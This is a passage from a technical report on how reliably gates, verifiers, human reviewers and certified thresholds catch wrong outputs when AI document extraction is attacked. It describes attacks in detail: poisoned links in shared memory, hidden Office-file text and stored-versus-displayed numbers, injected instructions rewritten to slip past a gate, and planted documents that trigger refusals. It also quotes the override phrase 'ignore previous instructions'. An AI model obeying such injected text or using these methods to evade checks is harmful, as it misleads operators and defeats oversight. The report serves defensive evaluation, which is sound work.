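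The gate they tested flags links written by an untrusted party, removes every selected record within a set distance of a flagged link, and fills the gaps with the next records in the ranking. Under attack, it flagged exactly the attacker's links, which is better information than a real operator would have. Even so, with the distance set to two steps, the gate lowered answer accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the attack itself. In a second memory system, the gate lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and the attack by 0.3.

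The gate did this damage because the attacker chose where the links went. Each link had one end at a person or thing named in the question, close to the records the agent needed. In the first system, under one type of attack, the five selected records included a correct one for 50% of questions. Removing only the records that the links pointed at raised this to 54%, recovering about half of the loss. Removing records up to two steps away lowered it to 17%, and going to three steps lowered it to almost zero.

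The attack itself did little damage here, but attacks on other memory systems can do more. When one system ranked facts by how often people had mentioned them, an attacker who resubmitted a few of another user's facts made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. The comparison with the gate also shows how withholding answers can serve the attacker. If a gate treats everything near a suspicious document as suspicious, a forger could try to delay a supplier's valid invoices by planting links to that supplier.

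Fei and colleagues got much better results by removing the attacker's influence before the software chose what to read, which had also helped with the web pages. Their rule ignores another party's links unless they touch that party's own records. With this rule, a correct record was among the five for about 59% of questions, nearly the same as when they deleted the attacker's links.

### A verifier that discards true findings

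The memory gate withheld the right records because of where the attacker put the links. A verifier can also withhold correct outputs because it is too strict. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) extracts hackers' methods from security reports and matches them to a standard catalogue. Three language models propose methods, and the system accepts any that all three propose. The models write arguments for and against each of the others, and the system accepts those with a high enough final score.

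Jin and Shin then kept the same proposals but replaced the arguments with a single language model as verifier. They scored precision, which is the same as accepted accuracy, and recall, the share of the right methods that the system found. On 31 unaltered reports, the results were as follows:

| Method of checking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from three models | 72.2% | 63.5% |
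| Single verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | 71.4% | 46.0% |

The single verifier accepted about a quarter fewer right methods than were accepted using the arguments and, going by these averages, about a quarter fewer wrong ones. Randomly discarding a quarter of the methods accepted using the arguments would have had nearly the same effect. Reporting only the accuracy of accepted methods would make the two approaches look equivalent, although the single verifier would leave people much more to find or restore.

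The single verifier lost these true findings on reports that nobody had attacked. Jin and Shin state that the arguments kept their advantage in F1 score on attacked reports, but F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether the single verifier was still losing true findings or had started to accept false ones. The comparison also depended on training, as the single verifier's F1 score was slightly higher with models that hadn't been specially trained for the task.

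The full system was tested on three kinds of altered report. The first contained false statements about the hackers' methods, the second contained passages from unrelated reports, and the third contained evidence that a language model had reworded to make it harder to recognise. The table compares the system with GPT-5.5, which read each report once with no separate check. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

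| Reports | Full system | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.2%, 63.5% | 33.5%, 56.1% |
| False statements added | 66.2%, 57.6% | 26.6%, 51.2% |
| Unrelated passages added | 65.7%, 55.1% | 27.8%, 50.4% |
| Evidence reworded | 69.6%, 54.5% | 32.0%, 51.1% |

The full system was more accurate throughout, but it lost 6 to 9 points of recall under every attack, including the two designed to add false findings. Jin and Shin say that it loses precision only half as fast as GPT-5.5. That is true in relative terms, since it lost 7% of its original precision and GPT-5.5 lost 14%. In percentage points, both lost about 5 on average. The system's advantage under attack therefore comes mainly from starting with much higher precision. That still matters to an operator, but it isn't evidence that the check resists attacks especially well.

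### What a test should report

The most useful results would be counts of the correct and wrong outputs that the gate released and withheld, reported separately for honest and attacked inputs. "Correct" should mean true to the facts, so a faithful copy of a forgery counts as wrong. These eight counts give a, s, m and coverage for each group, and show whether s is higher than m, which is the condition for a gate to raise accuracy.

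They also let readers change the attack share. A test may use half forged documents when a real business receives one in a thousand. If h marks honest inputs, k marks attacked ones and C is coverage, then accepted accuracy at an attack share of π is

[(1 − π) aₕsₕ + π aₖsₖ] / [(1 − π) Cₕ + π Cₖ].

A single figure for a mixed stream, such as Khan and Akhil's 79.5%, applies only to that mixture.

Attack success rates can't replace these counts, because even a useless planner can have a rate of 0%. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, a planner with no gate and no decision rule in its prompt had a sensor-attack success rate of 0%. It had scheduled an overhaul in all 300 unattacked trials, so an attack had nothing to change, and the scoring never counted an overhaul as harmful.

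The comparison should include random withholding at the same coverage, which revealed that one of Khan and Akhil's checks was almost worthless. This matters even more when a test measures errors after human review, because reviewers correct some errors even in a random sample. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) used a similar control for software that chooses which language model should answer each request. It shuffled the software's predictions among the requests, which kept the software's general preferences but removed any information about individual requests. For a gate, a tester could shuffle the pass and fail results. Shuffling them separately within honest and attacked inputs would also show how much of a change in accuracy came from releasing different proportions of each.

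Testers should choose thresholds and baselines before they see the test answers. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much better a baseline looks when testers pick the best single model with hindsight. On one set of safety tests, hindsight lowered the baseline's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the test requests resembled the earlier ones. The reduction grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points when the requests came from new categories, which is the situation a gate faces whenever an attacker tries something new.

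For the same reason, a test should include kinds of attack that weren't used to develop the gate. Khan and Akhil used four kinds of attack to develop a filter that cleans suspicious text, then froze its code before testing it on other kinds. The filter cut the text injections it was built for by 72%, but cut unfamiliar injected sentences by only 27%.

An attacker who can try again is even harder to stop. With the filter in place, the average fixed attack changed 18% of right answers. When Khan and Akhil counted an answer as lost if any of 34 attacks changed it, the figure was 84%. Arunkumar and colleagues let the attacker optimise the sensor disturbance against each defence. The table shows how often a healthy engine's readings led to a false order for immediate maintenance.

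| Defence | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for unusual readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Predictor retrained on attacked readings | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Rejecting uncertain estimates | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Monitor based on the engine's history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector did best of the four against the fixed attack, but it had no way to limit how far an estimate could move while the readings still looked normal. The monitor limits each change directly. Even so, the 4.6% applies only to an attacker who acts once. An attacker who shifted the estimates a little at a time caused false orders on 63.8% of healthy readings, because every estimate that passed became part of the history for the next check. A test of a document gate should likewise include attackers who submit several documents and learn from the results.

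Adapting an attack to pass a gate can also weaken it. Ghadamyari and Habibi had a language model rewrite hidden instructions up to eight times, with access to the gate's score and the resulting answer. Every rewritten page scored low enough to pass, but only 3.5% of the rewritten attacks worked, compared with 6.5% of the originals. The rewrites no longer addressed the AI directly, so the AI was less likely to obey them. A forged invoice avoids this problem because a false amount needs no instruction to take effect. A test therefore needs to record both whether the input passed and whether the wrong output was released.

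It should also state what happens after a rejection. Retrying made the engine validator harmful, and the web-page filter failed because it had no replacement passages. Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar dependence in a simulated system that passes a request to a second model if the first reports an attack. One attack that made the first model less likely to report could raise or lower the estimated harm depending on the second model, which detection rates alone would not have shown.

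Every rate needs a confidence interval, especially a rate of zero. If each attacked document has a probability p of passing, the chance that none passes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Zero false passes in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no false passes.

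Arunkumar and colleagues' validator had this result against the text attack, which succeeded in none of 300 trials. The validator rejects successful attacks by definition, so the trials could reveal only faults in the software. They also drew on 200 planted passages, so some were presumably repeated, and repeating an attack provides less information than trying a new one. A document test with 300 copies of one forged template would have the same weakness, and its 1% limit wouldn't apply to a forger who used a different template.

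## Does human review correct what the gate sends it?

Reviewers fix many of the errors they receive, but they miss some and occasionally change a value that was right. Review makes the whole system more accurate only if reviewers make fewer mistakes than the extractor made on the same items. It doesn't correct wrong outputs that pass the gate, and in both invented examples of attacked batches, about 90% of the wrong values caused by attacks passed it.

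### When review lowers total error

Let C be coverage, e the share of outputs sent to review that the extractor got wrong, and r the share still wrong after review. If a business releases everything unreviewed, its total error is

C × selective risk + (1 − C)e.

Review replaces e with r and does not change the first term. Total error changes by (1 − C)(r − e), so it falls only if r is lower than e.

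If reviewers leave a share u of the wrong values wrong and spoil a share o of the right ones, then r = eu + (1 − e)o. Review helps when it repairs more values than it spoils, so even careful reviewers risk doing more harm than good when most of the queue is already correct. Lonkar recommends counting four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes, and ambiguous cases that go to someone else. The first two counts give u for the cases reviewers settle themselves. To estimate o, the operator also needs to count the correct outputs that reviewers leave unchanged.

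The next table applies the rule to the two invented batches of 1,000 inputs. The gate fails on attacked inputs in one batch and favours tidy forgeries in the other. In both batches, reviewers misjudge 10% of the items they see.

| | Gate that fails on attacks | Gate that favours tidy pages |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent to review | 140 | 410 |
| Wrong before review | 40 (28.6%) | 38 (9.3%) |
| Wrong after review | 14 | 41 |
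| Wrong and released | 120 | 122 |
| Total error with no gate | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Total error with gate and review | 13.4% | 16.3% |

With the second gate, the business pays for 410 reviews and ends up with three more errors than if it had released everything.

A flat 10% is also optimistic when some of the pages are forged. In the first batch, 12 of the 40 wrong outputs sent to review came from attacked inputs. If those outputs match the forged pages and reviewers only compare values with the page, all 12 stay wrong and total error is about 14.5%. Under the same assumptions, total error in the second batch is 17.2%.

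A reviewer who is less accurate than the extractor on average can still help if they are more accurate on the items sent to review. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested this with a second model, Gemma 4 31B, in place of the reviewer. The small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts and Gemma on 87.5%. Sending Gemma the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%, so its error rate on those answers must have been about 7 points lower than the small model's. The paper reports no interval for this gain and claims no improvement. With another version of the small model, the same step lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%, so Gemma's error rate on the answers it received must have been about 12 points higher than the small model's.

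### Errors that reviewers never receive

Even perfect reviewers would leave total error at 12% in both batches, because they never see the wrong values that the gate released. If attackers learn to pass the validators, fewer wrong values will reach the review queue, and an operator who watches only the queue could wrongly conclude that the extractor has improved.

A random audit of released outputs would supply the missing count. Suppose the operator of the first gate checks 200 of its 860 releases and finds 28 wrong. That rate of 14% suggests about 120 errors among all the releases. Reviewers found 40 in the queue, so the operator can estimate m, the pass rate of wrong outputs, as 120/160, or 75%. The estimate is rough, since 28 errors in 200 could come from a true rate anywhere from 10% to almost 20%. An audit corrects only the errors it samples, so its main use is to measure the gate.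 If the sample is random, an attacker can't avoid the audit by passing the validators.

The auditor needs evidence from outside the document. In the same batch, attacks account for 108 of the 120 released errors. If all 108 are values copied accurately from forged pages, an auditor who compares values with pages will find errors in about 1.4% of releases, when 14% contain them. Rare attacks are hard to find with any random check. If one release in 1,000 contains a forged value, a random audit of 300 releases has only a 26% chance of including such a release.

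In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. At least three law students checked each case against the legal requirements. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment.

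Court staff had reviewed these cases, spending an average of about four minutes on each, with no automatic gate involved. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the audit covered. An audit should sample reviewed items as well as unreviewed releases, because it would otherwise miss errors like these. The students worked from the case files, so they couldn't have detected a fabricated record that was complete and consistent.

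### What a reviewer can see on the page

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied how an output can come to differ from the displayed page in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. People see what the Office program displays, while most AI tools read text that separate software extracts from the file. (Li calls this software an extractor, but here the word is reserved for the model that proposes a value.)

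Li placed marked text in many parts of test files and ran ten widely used text-extraction programs on them. In 19 places, at least one program read text that a person wouldn't see, including hidden rows and speaker notes. In 12 other places, at least one program dropped text that a person would see, such as footers and footnotes. Programs also changed how visible content read. A spreadsheet can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet programs returned the stored number.

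Li built five attacks from these differences and tried each one ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. None of the attacks contained instructions to the model. An attempt succeeded if the system gave the attacker's reading without noting a discrepancy, and 64% of the 400 attempts succeeded. The last column below is a judgement about what a reviewer would find when checking a reported value against the displayed page.

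| Attack | Success rate | Would the comparison expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Store a number that displays differently | 88% | Yes, the amounts differ |
| Add a hidden false claim | 65% | Yes, the claim isn't on the page |
| Hide a prefix, so "authorized" becomes "unauthorized" | 61% | Yes, if the reviewer reads closely |
| Put a limit or exception where the software won't read it | 58% | Often not |
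| Arrange text boxes so that the software reads them in another order | 50% | Yes, but the words are all there |

Omission is the hardest to notice because every value in the output can match the page. In Li's example, a pump manual gives a maximum pressure of 80 psi in the footer, and a summary leaves it out. The reviewer would have to read the whole page to find what was missing. When Li asked three models for the limit directly, all of them answered that the document didn't state it. If a form had a required field for maximum pressure, an answer like that would leave the field blank, and the reviewer would know which value to look for.

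Accidental omissions cause the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but omissions may be particularly hard to identify. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), the task was to collect data from studies for evidence reviews. Missed items were the most common error both with and without AI assistance, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

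The comparison works only if the review screen shows the document as its Office program would. A reviewer who sees the extracted text instead reads the same false text as the model. Lonkar's design therefore gives reviewers the original image, the location of the value and the exact words there.

A reviewer can also correct an error only if the gate sends the item to review. When Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the spreadsheet with the inflated total, the model checked the total against the line items. The software had inflated both by the same factor, so they matched. An arithmetic validator would have passed the total too, so no reviewer would have compared it with the page. An operator cannot send every file with hidden text or a footer to a person either, since 7% of the ordinary Word documents that Li sampled contained hidden text and 56% had footers.

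### How accurate reviewers are

People who check a machine's suggestions tend to accept too many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and says its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested human reviewers on a task close to document review. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers chose the figures themselves so they could plant errors like those language models make. They scored each worker on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

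Workers judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. On one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules.

Since 57% of the suggested figures were wrong, a 33% error rate in judging them was an improvement. The same error rate would reduce accuracy in the first batch above, where only 28.6% of the outputs sent to review were wrong. Professional reviewers should make fewer errors than Beck and colleagues' workers, who were paid £1.95 for the whole task and saw some tables that needed specialist knowledge. But replacing a wrong figure with the right one is harder than spotting it, so the error rate for corrections would be higher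 than the rate for judgments alone.

Beck and colleagues varied the working conditions as well:

- Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but left more correct figures alone, and accuracy hardly changed.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.
- Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.
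- Seeing three wrong figures at the start, instead of three right ones, had no meaningful effect on later judgements.

The last result is mildly reassuring for a gate because it suggests that an attacker who first submits a run of honest documents wouldn't necessarily make reviewers less careful. However, three examples are a weak test.

Wrong suggestions can badly mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

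*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all gave experts tasks that suited their work, and similarly designed studies that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. An accounts clerk who has to answer for a wrong payment may therefore do better than Beck and colleagues' workers.

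The court study supports this view. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to decide whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students with an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and cited the passage it relied on. Averaging the published figures for the seven requirements gives these results:

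| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had caught. For the total-error rule, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, which shows what people added to the machine's answers. The gain was about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. The students reviewed ordinary cases, and the gain might have been larger or smaller if a gate had sent them only the doubtful ones.

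People also make mistakes when they work without AI. In Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, people working alone extracted 11.0% of values incorrectly, compared with 9.0% with AI assistance, which also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The 10% error rate assumed in the two batches is therefore realistic for careful work on documents that nobody has tampered with.

Hiding the machine's value stops reviewers from copying it but may not fully restore their accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with breathing failure. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When those predictions were withheld and clinicians were told that the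 model deferred to them, accuracy recovered only partly, and they failed to give needed treatments more often than when no AI was involved.

Telling people that a system has declined to answer can therefore change what they decide. If an operator estimates r from ordinary manual work, the figure may be different when reviewers know that a gate has flagged the item. Document reviewers might become more suspicious of flagged items or might read too much into a blank, and we can't tell which from Jabbour and colleagues' results.

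### Attacks that aim at rejection

An attacker may want outputs rejected. In the first section's invented table, pushing 100 correct outputs into review increased the queue from 125 to 225. At the 55 seconds per item that Beck and colleagues' workers took, reviewing the queue would take 3.4 hours instead of 1.9. If the reviewers stayed as careful, they would wrongly change about four more correct values. The share of wrong values in the queue would fall from 64% to 36%, so a much lower rate of reviewer error would be enough to make review not worthwhile.

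If the business has no spare reviewers, each item gets less time. The Los Angeles court's staff had about four minutes for cases that took Worledge and colleagues' annotators 14 minutes. An operator could instead clear the backlog by loosening the gate so that it sends fewer items to review. An attacker may be waiting for the operator to do this.

Rejections can be easy to cause, although this has mostly been shown in systems that screen content for safety. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pet photos, too slightly for people to notice. Four models that screen images for unsafe content then rejected them about four times in five. The attacker doesn't need to submit the pictures, since other people can download them and have their own requests refused. But Shi and colleagues assumed the attacker had full access to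 the screening model's internal values, which is realistic for openly published models and much less so for private ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed no such access in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. They attacked a system that answers questions from documents it retrieves, adding one document for each question they wanted to block. Each added document made a harmless question appear risky to answer, so the model refused. Across nine models and three sets of questions, with a filter for injected instructions in place, the attack's success rate was about two-thirds higher than the average for the best earlier attacks. The attack works on models it wasn't developed on because different developers train their models to refuse similar things.

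In a document gate, a refusal would normally send the item to a person, so these attacks would cause delay and expense more often than a complete loss of service. As with the links planted in a shared memory, they can harm someone other than the sender. An operator can limit this harm by counting each sender's rejections and keeping one sender's backlog from delaying everyone else's documents.

### Spending scarce review time

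Some operators try to save time by reviewing only the fields where machines do badly. *Who Fails Where?* recommends mandatory human checks for categories and free text, and automatic validation for dates and numbers, with people checking only the exceptions. That division suits accidental errors, but a forger is likely to change an amount or a date, and this plan mostly leaves those fields to the validators.

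Estimates of the time saved can also be optimistic. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), language models made about 7,000 field checks on 200 applications, and 76% of the checks needed no human intervention. An operator may have to review more than the remaining eight or so checks per application, because the 76% includes every check that turned out to be right, and the operator doesn't know in advance which those are.

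In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) aim to minimise reviewers' time. They consider mathematical research in which AI proposes many solutions but few are valid. A verifier discards some of the solutions, and experts check the rest. They first cap the share of valid solutions that the verifier may discard, for example at 5%, and then maximise the share of invalid ones it discards.

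If p is the share of solutions that are valid, and s and m are the pass rates of valid and invalid ones, experts must check this many solutions for each valid one they receive:

1 + (1 − p)m / (ps).

Suppose 5% of solutions are valid, s is 0.95 and m is 0.30. Experts then check seven solutions for each valid one. If a better verifier cuts m by 46%, they check about four. (These inputs are invented, apart from the 46%, which is Nie and colleagues' average result.)

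That reduction came from splitting the work into two steps. The first searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors. The second judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. A solution fails if the second step confirms any error. The reduction is relative to a method that collects several verdicts from a model and counts the votes. That method stopped improving as the number of votes grew. Training the second step raised the average reduction to 57%.

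Those figures come from mathematics problems with known answers. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold to meet the cap on the test problems themselves. An operator would have to estimate the threshold from a separate sample, and it might then fail to meet the cap. Nobody had written the solutions to deceive the verifier.

A document gate uses its reviewers the other way round, because it releases the outputs that pass and sends reviewers the ones that fail. The equivalent aim would be to cap the share of wrong outputs that the gate releases, then send reviewers as few correct ones as possible. Splitting the work could still help, because a reviewer given a specific suspicion, such as a total that doesn't match line four, has less to search than one given a whole page. But a consistent forgery contains no internal error for the first step to find, and an operator can verify the cap on released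 errors only by auditing releases against outside evidence.

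## Can a gate guarantee its error rate when inputs are attacked?

A gate can guarantee a limit on released errors if future documents resemble those used to set its threshold, but an attacker can break that condition. Some methods provide guarantees without that condition, but they need things a document gate may not have, such as a large batch of inputs to compare, or prompt and honest reports of which released values were wrong.

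### Certifying a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a typical method. They developed it for language models that answer questions, but the steps would be the same for extracted fields:

1. Run the finished extractor on a held-out calibration set of documents with known answers. For each output, record an uncertainty score and whether the output is wrong.
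2. Choose K candidate thresholds before looking at those results.
3. For each threshold, count the outputs it would release and the errors among them. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at a confidence of 1 − δ/K.
4. Keep the thresholds whose upper limit is no higher than α, the error rate the operator will accept. Use the one that releases the most outputs.

If no threshold qualifies, the operator gets no certificate, as happened with Liu and Chen's gate for company filings.

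The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it will return either no threshold or one whose true selective risk is at most α. If δ is 5%, the chance that the calibration set produces a threshold with risk above α is at most 1 in 20. Dividing δ by K is necessary because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode leaves out this division and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so their proof doesn't cover a gate built from the pseudocode alone.

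The choice of upper limit in step 3 makes a large difference to the amount of data needed. Suppose α is 1%, δ is 5% and there are ten candidate thresholds. With an exact binomial limit, a threshold qualifies if it releases 528 calibration outputs and none is wrong. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that the method also allows, it would have to release about 26,500 without an error. (These are illustrative calculations.)

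*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes Learn Then Test, a 2021 framework, as a general way to control risk, including a gate's selective risk. Split conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A payment system needs a single amount, so a limit on selective risk suits it better.

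A certificate covers only what the calibration labels count as an error. If the labels come from page images, a forged amount that is copied accurately counts as correct, and the gate could release any number of these without exceeding its certified error rate.

### How an attacker breaks the promise

The proof assumes that calibration documents and future documents are drawn independently from the same population. An attacker can violate this assumption deliberately, but new kinds of non-malicious input can violate it too. For example, Khan and Akhil's thresholds produced more false alarms than planned on unfamiliar texts.

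Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds a single input that a classifier gets wrong can repeat it. A gate certified at a 1% error rate may well release a few such inputs, which the certificate allows for because they are rare among honest documents. By submitting one of them repeatedly, an attacker could push the error rate above 1%.

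A builder could add forgeries to the calibration set. The certificate would then cover those kinds of forgery in those proportions, but an attacker could still send other kinds or a higher proportion.

The worst case is easy to calculate if "wrong" means false to the facts. Suppose a share π of inputs is attacked, and every attacked input passes the gate and is wrong. The other 1 − π are honest. The gate releases a share c of them, and at most a share α of those releases is wrong. Out of all inputs, the releases are then (1 − π)c honest ones and π attacked ones, and the errors among them are at most (1 − π)cα and π. The selective risk is therefore at most

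((1 − π)cα + π) / ((1 − π)c + π).

The table applies this to two invented gates. The first releases 80% of honest outputs with a certified risk of 1%. The second is stricter and releases 40% with a certified risk of 0.1%.

| Attack share | Worst-case risk, first gate | Worst-case risk, stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
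| 20% | 24.6% | 38.5% |

At an attack share of 1%, the first gate's certified risk is already less than half its worst-case risk. The stricter gate has a lower error rate than the first when attacks are very rare, but a higher one at an attack share of 1% or more, because it releases fewer honest values and the attacker's values make up a larger share of those it releases.

The formula also limits the share of inputs that can be attacks. To keep selective risk below β, π/(1 − π) must be below c(β − α)/(1 − β). For the first gate and a target of 2%, attacks can make up at most 0.8% of inputs. Even if the gate never made a mistake on an honest document, the limit would be only 1.6%.

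Not all real attacks succeed. If the gate releases only a share k of attacked inputs, and all of those are wrong, πk replaces π where π stands alone in the formula. If the first gate stopped four-fifths of attacks, its risk at an attack share of 5% would be 2.3% instead of 7.1%. But k depends on the attacker's skill, and it can't be estimated from the calibration set unless that set contains similar attacks.

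### How common are attacks?

To use the formula, an operator needs a value for π. The largest count of one kind of attack comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches by hand, in groups where the wording and placement were alike. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses. (Their headline figure of about 15,300 injections adds results from targeted searches of two other databases, so it doesn't measure how common injections are.)

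It would be a mistake, for several reasons, to put 8 per million into the formula and conclude that the first gate's worst-case risk rises from 1% to only 1.001%.

The count covers web pages, most of which were not made to get a payment or a loan, whereas a person who sends an invoice or an application can gain from a false value. The count also varies greatly between sites, with all of the confirmed pages coming from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections themselves.

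Many of the injections weren't meant to pass off false information either. In the combined collection, about 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or source. These include 48 that promoted job candidates, which are probably the closest match to a document pipeline.

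The search also missed many attacks. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for explicit text because it leaves out most disguised wording, other languages, instructions inside images and pages that show AI systems different content. It also leaves out ordinary forgery, which needs no instructions.

Finally, an injection on a page doesn't always succeed. The researchers gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, and 1.1% or less in the other formats, which preserved signs that the instruction was hidden. The attacks that Watson and colleagues wrote for industrial documents succeeded in 65% of trials. Multiplying the share of web pages that contain injections by either success rate wouldn't give the error rate of any particular gate.

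An operator could estimate π from past fraud cases, but those include only detected forgeries. π can also change quickly, because attackers who learn that a forgery works can send more. A guarantee that held for any attack share would not require this estimate.

### Comparing the whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a gate can guarantee its error rate under attack in some settings. Their algorithm, Rejectron, sorts inputs into two classes but can leave some unclassified. It learns from labelled honest examples, then receives a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it rejects any. The attacker may replace any or all of the inputs in the batch, knowing the training data, the classifier and the algorithm.

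Rejectron uses a fixed family of possible classifiers, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two, and assumes that one member of the family is always right. With n training examples and n test inputs, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.
2. Search the family for a rival classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
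3. If the best rival disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the batch, stop and release h's answers for the inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the rival and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm chooses the rival that maximizes the share of the batch on which the two classifiers disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree. A single disagreement on the training examples therefore outweighs any possible gain on the batch. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

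Few errors remain when the algorithm stops because the family includes a classifier that is always right, and that classifier agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch's remaining inputs, the always-right classifier would disagree with h on all those errors. It would then qualify as a rival, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which rival is right, because it rejects any input on which a credible rival disagrees with h.

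Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Honest test inputs come from the same source, so it should reject few of those. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that it gets wrong and the share of honest inputs that it rejects are at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. (The honest inputs in this guarantee are the ones that made up the batch before the attacker altered any.)

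The guarantee needs a lot of data. In a hypothetical case with a simple family (d = 10), 100,000 training examples and a batch of the same size, the limits on errors and on rejected honest inputs are both about 6%. Reducing both limits to 1% would take about 4.6 million training examples and an equally large batch. An operator can instead lower the error limit by accepting more rejections, but with 100,000 examples, a 1% limit on errors raises the limit on rejected honest inputs to about 35%. Modern extractors belong to families with far larger values of d, for which the formula would give no useful limits at these sample sizes.

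A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some families of classifiers, errors and rejections must together be at least proportional to √(d/n), where n is the smaller of the training set and the batch. So a company that receives 500 invoices a day couldn't get a strong guarantee from a daily batch, however many labelled examples it had. Another limit applies when no classifier in the family is always right. If the best one is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both errors and rejections of unattacked inputs below 5%.

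The theorem also counts errors as a share of the whole batch. If the gate rejects half the batch, errors on 6% of all inputs could mean errors on 12% of the released inputs.

A gate has to examine the whole batch because repeated inputs look suspicious only as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this by testing classifiers on sets of handwritten letters. Half the images in each set were ordinary letters, and the other half were thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but doesn't examine the batch, rejected 24% of the attacked set, barely more than the 21% it rejected on ordinary letters.

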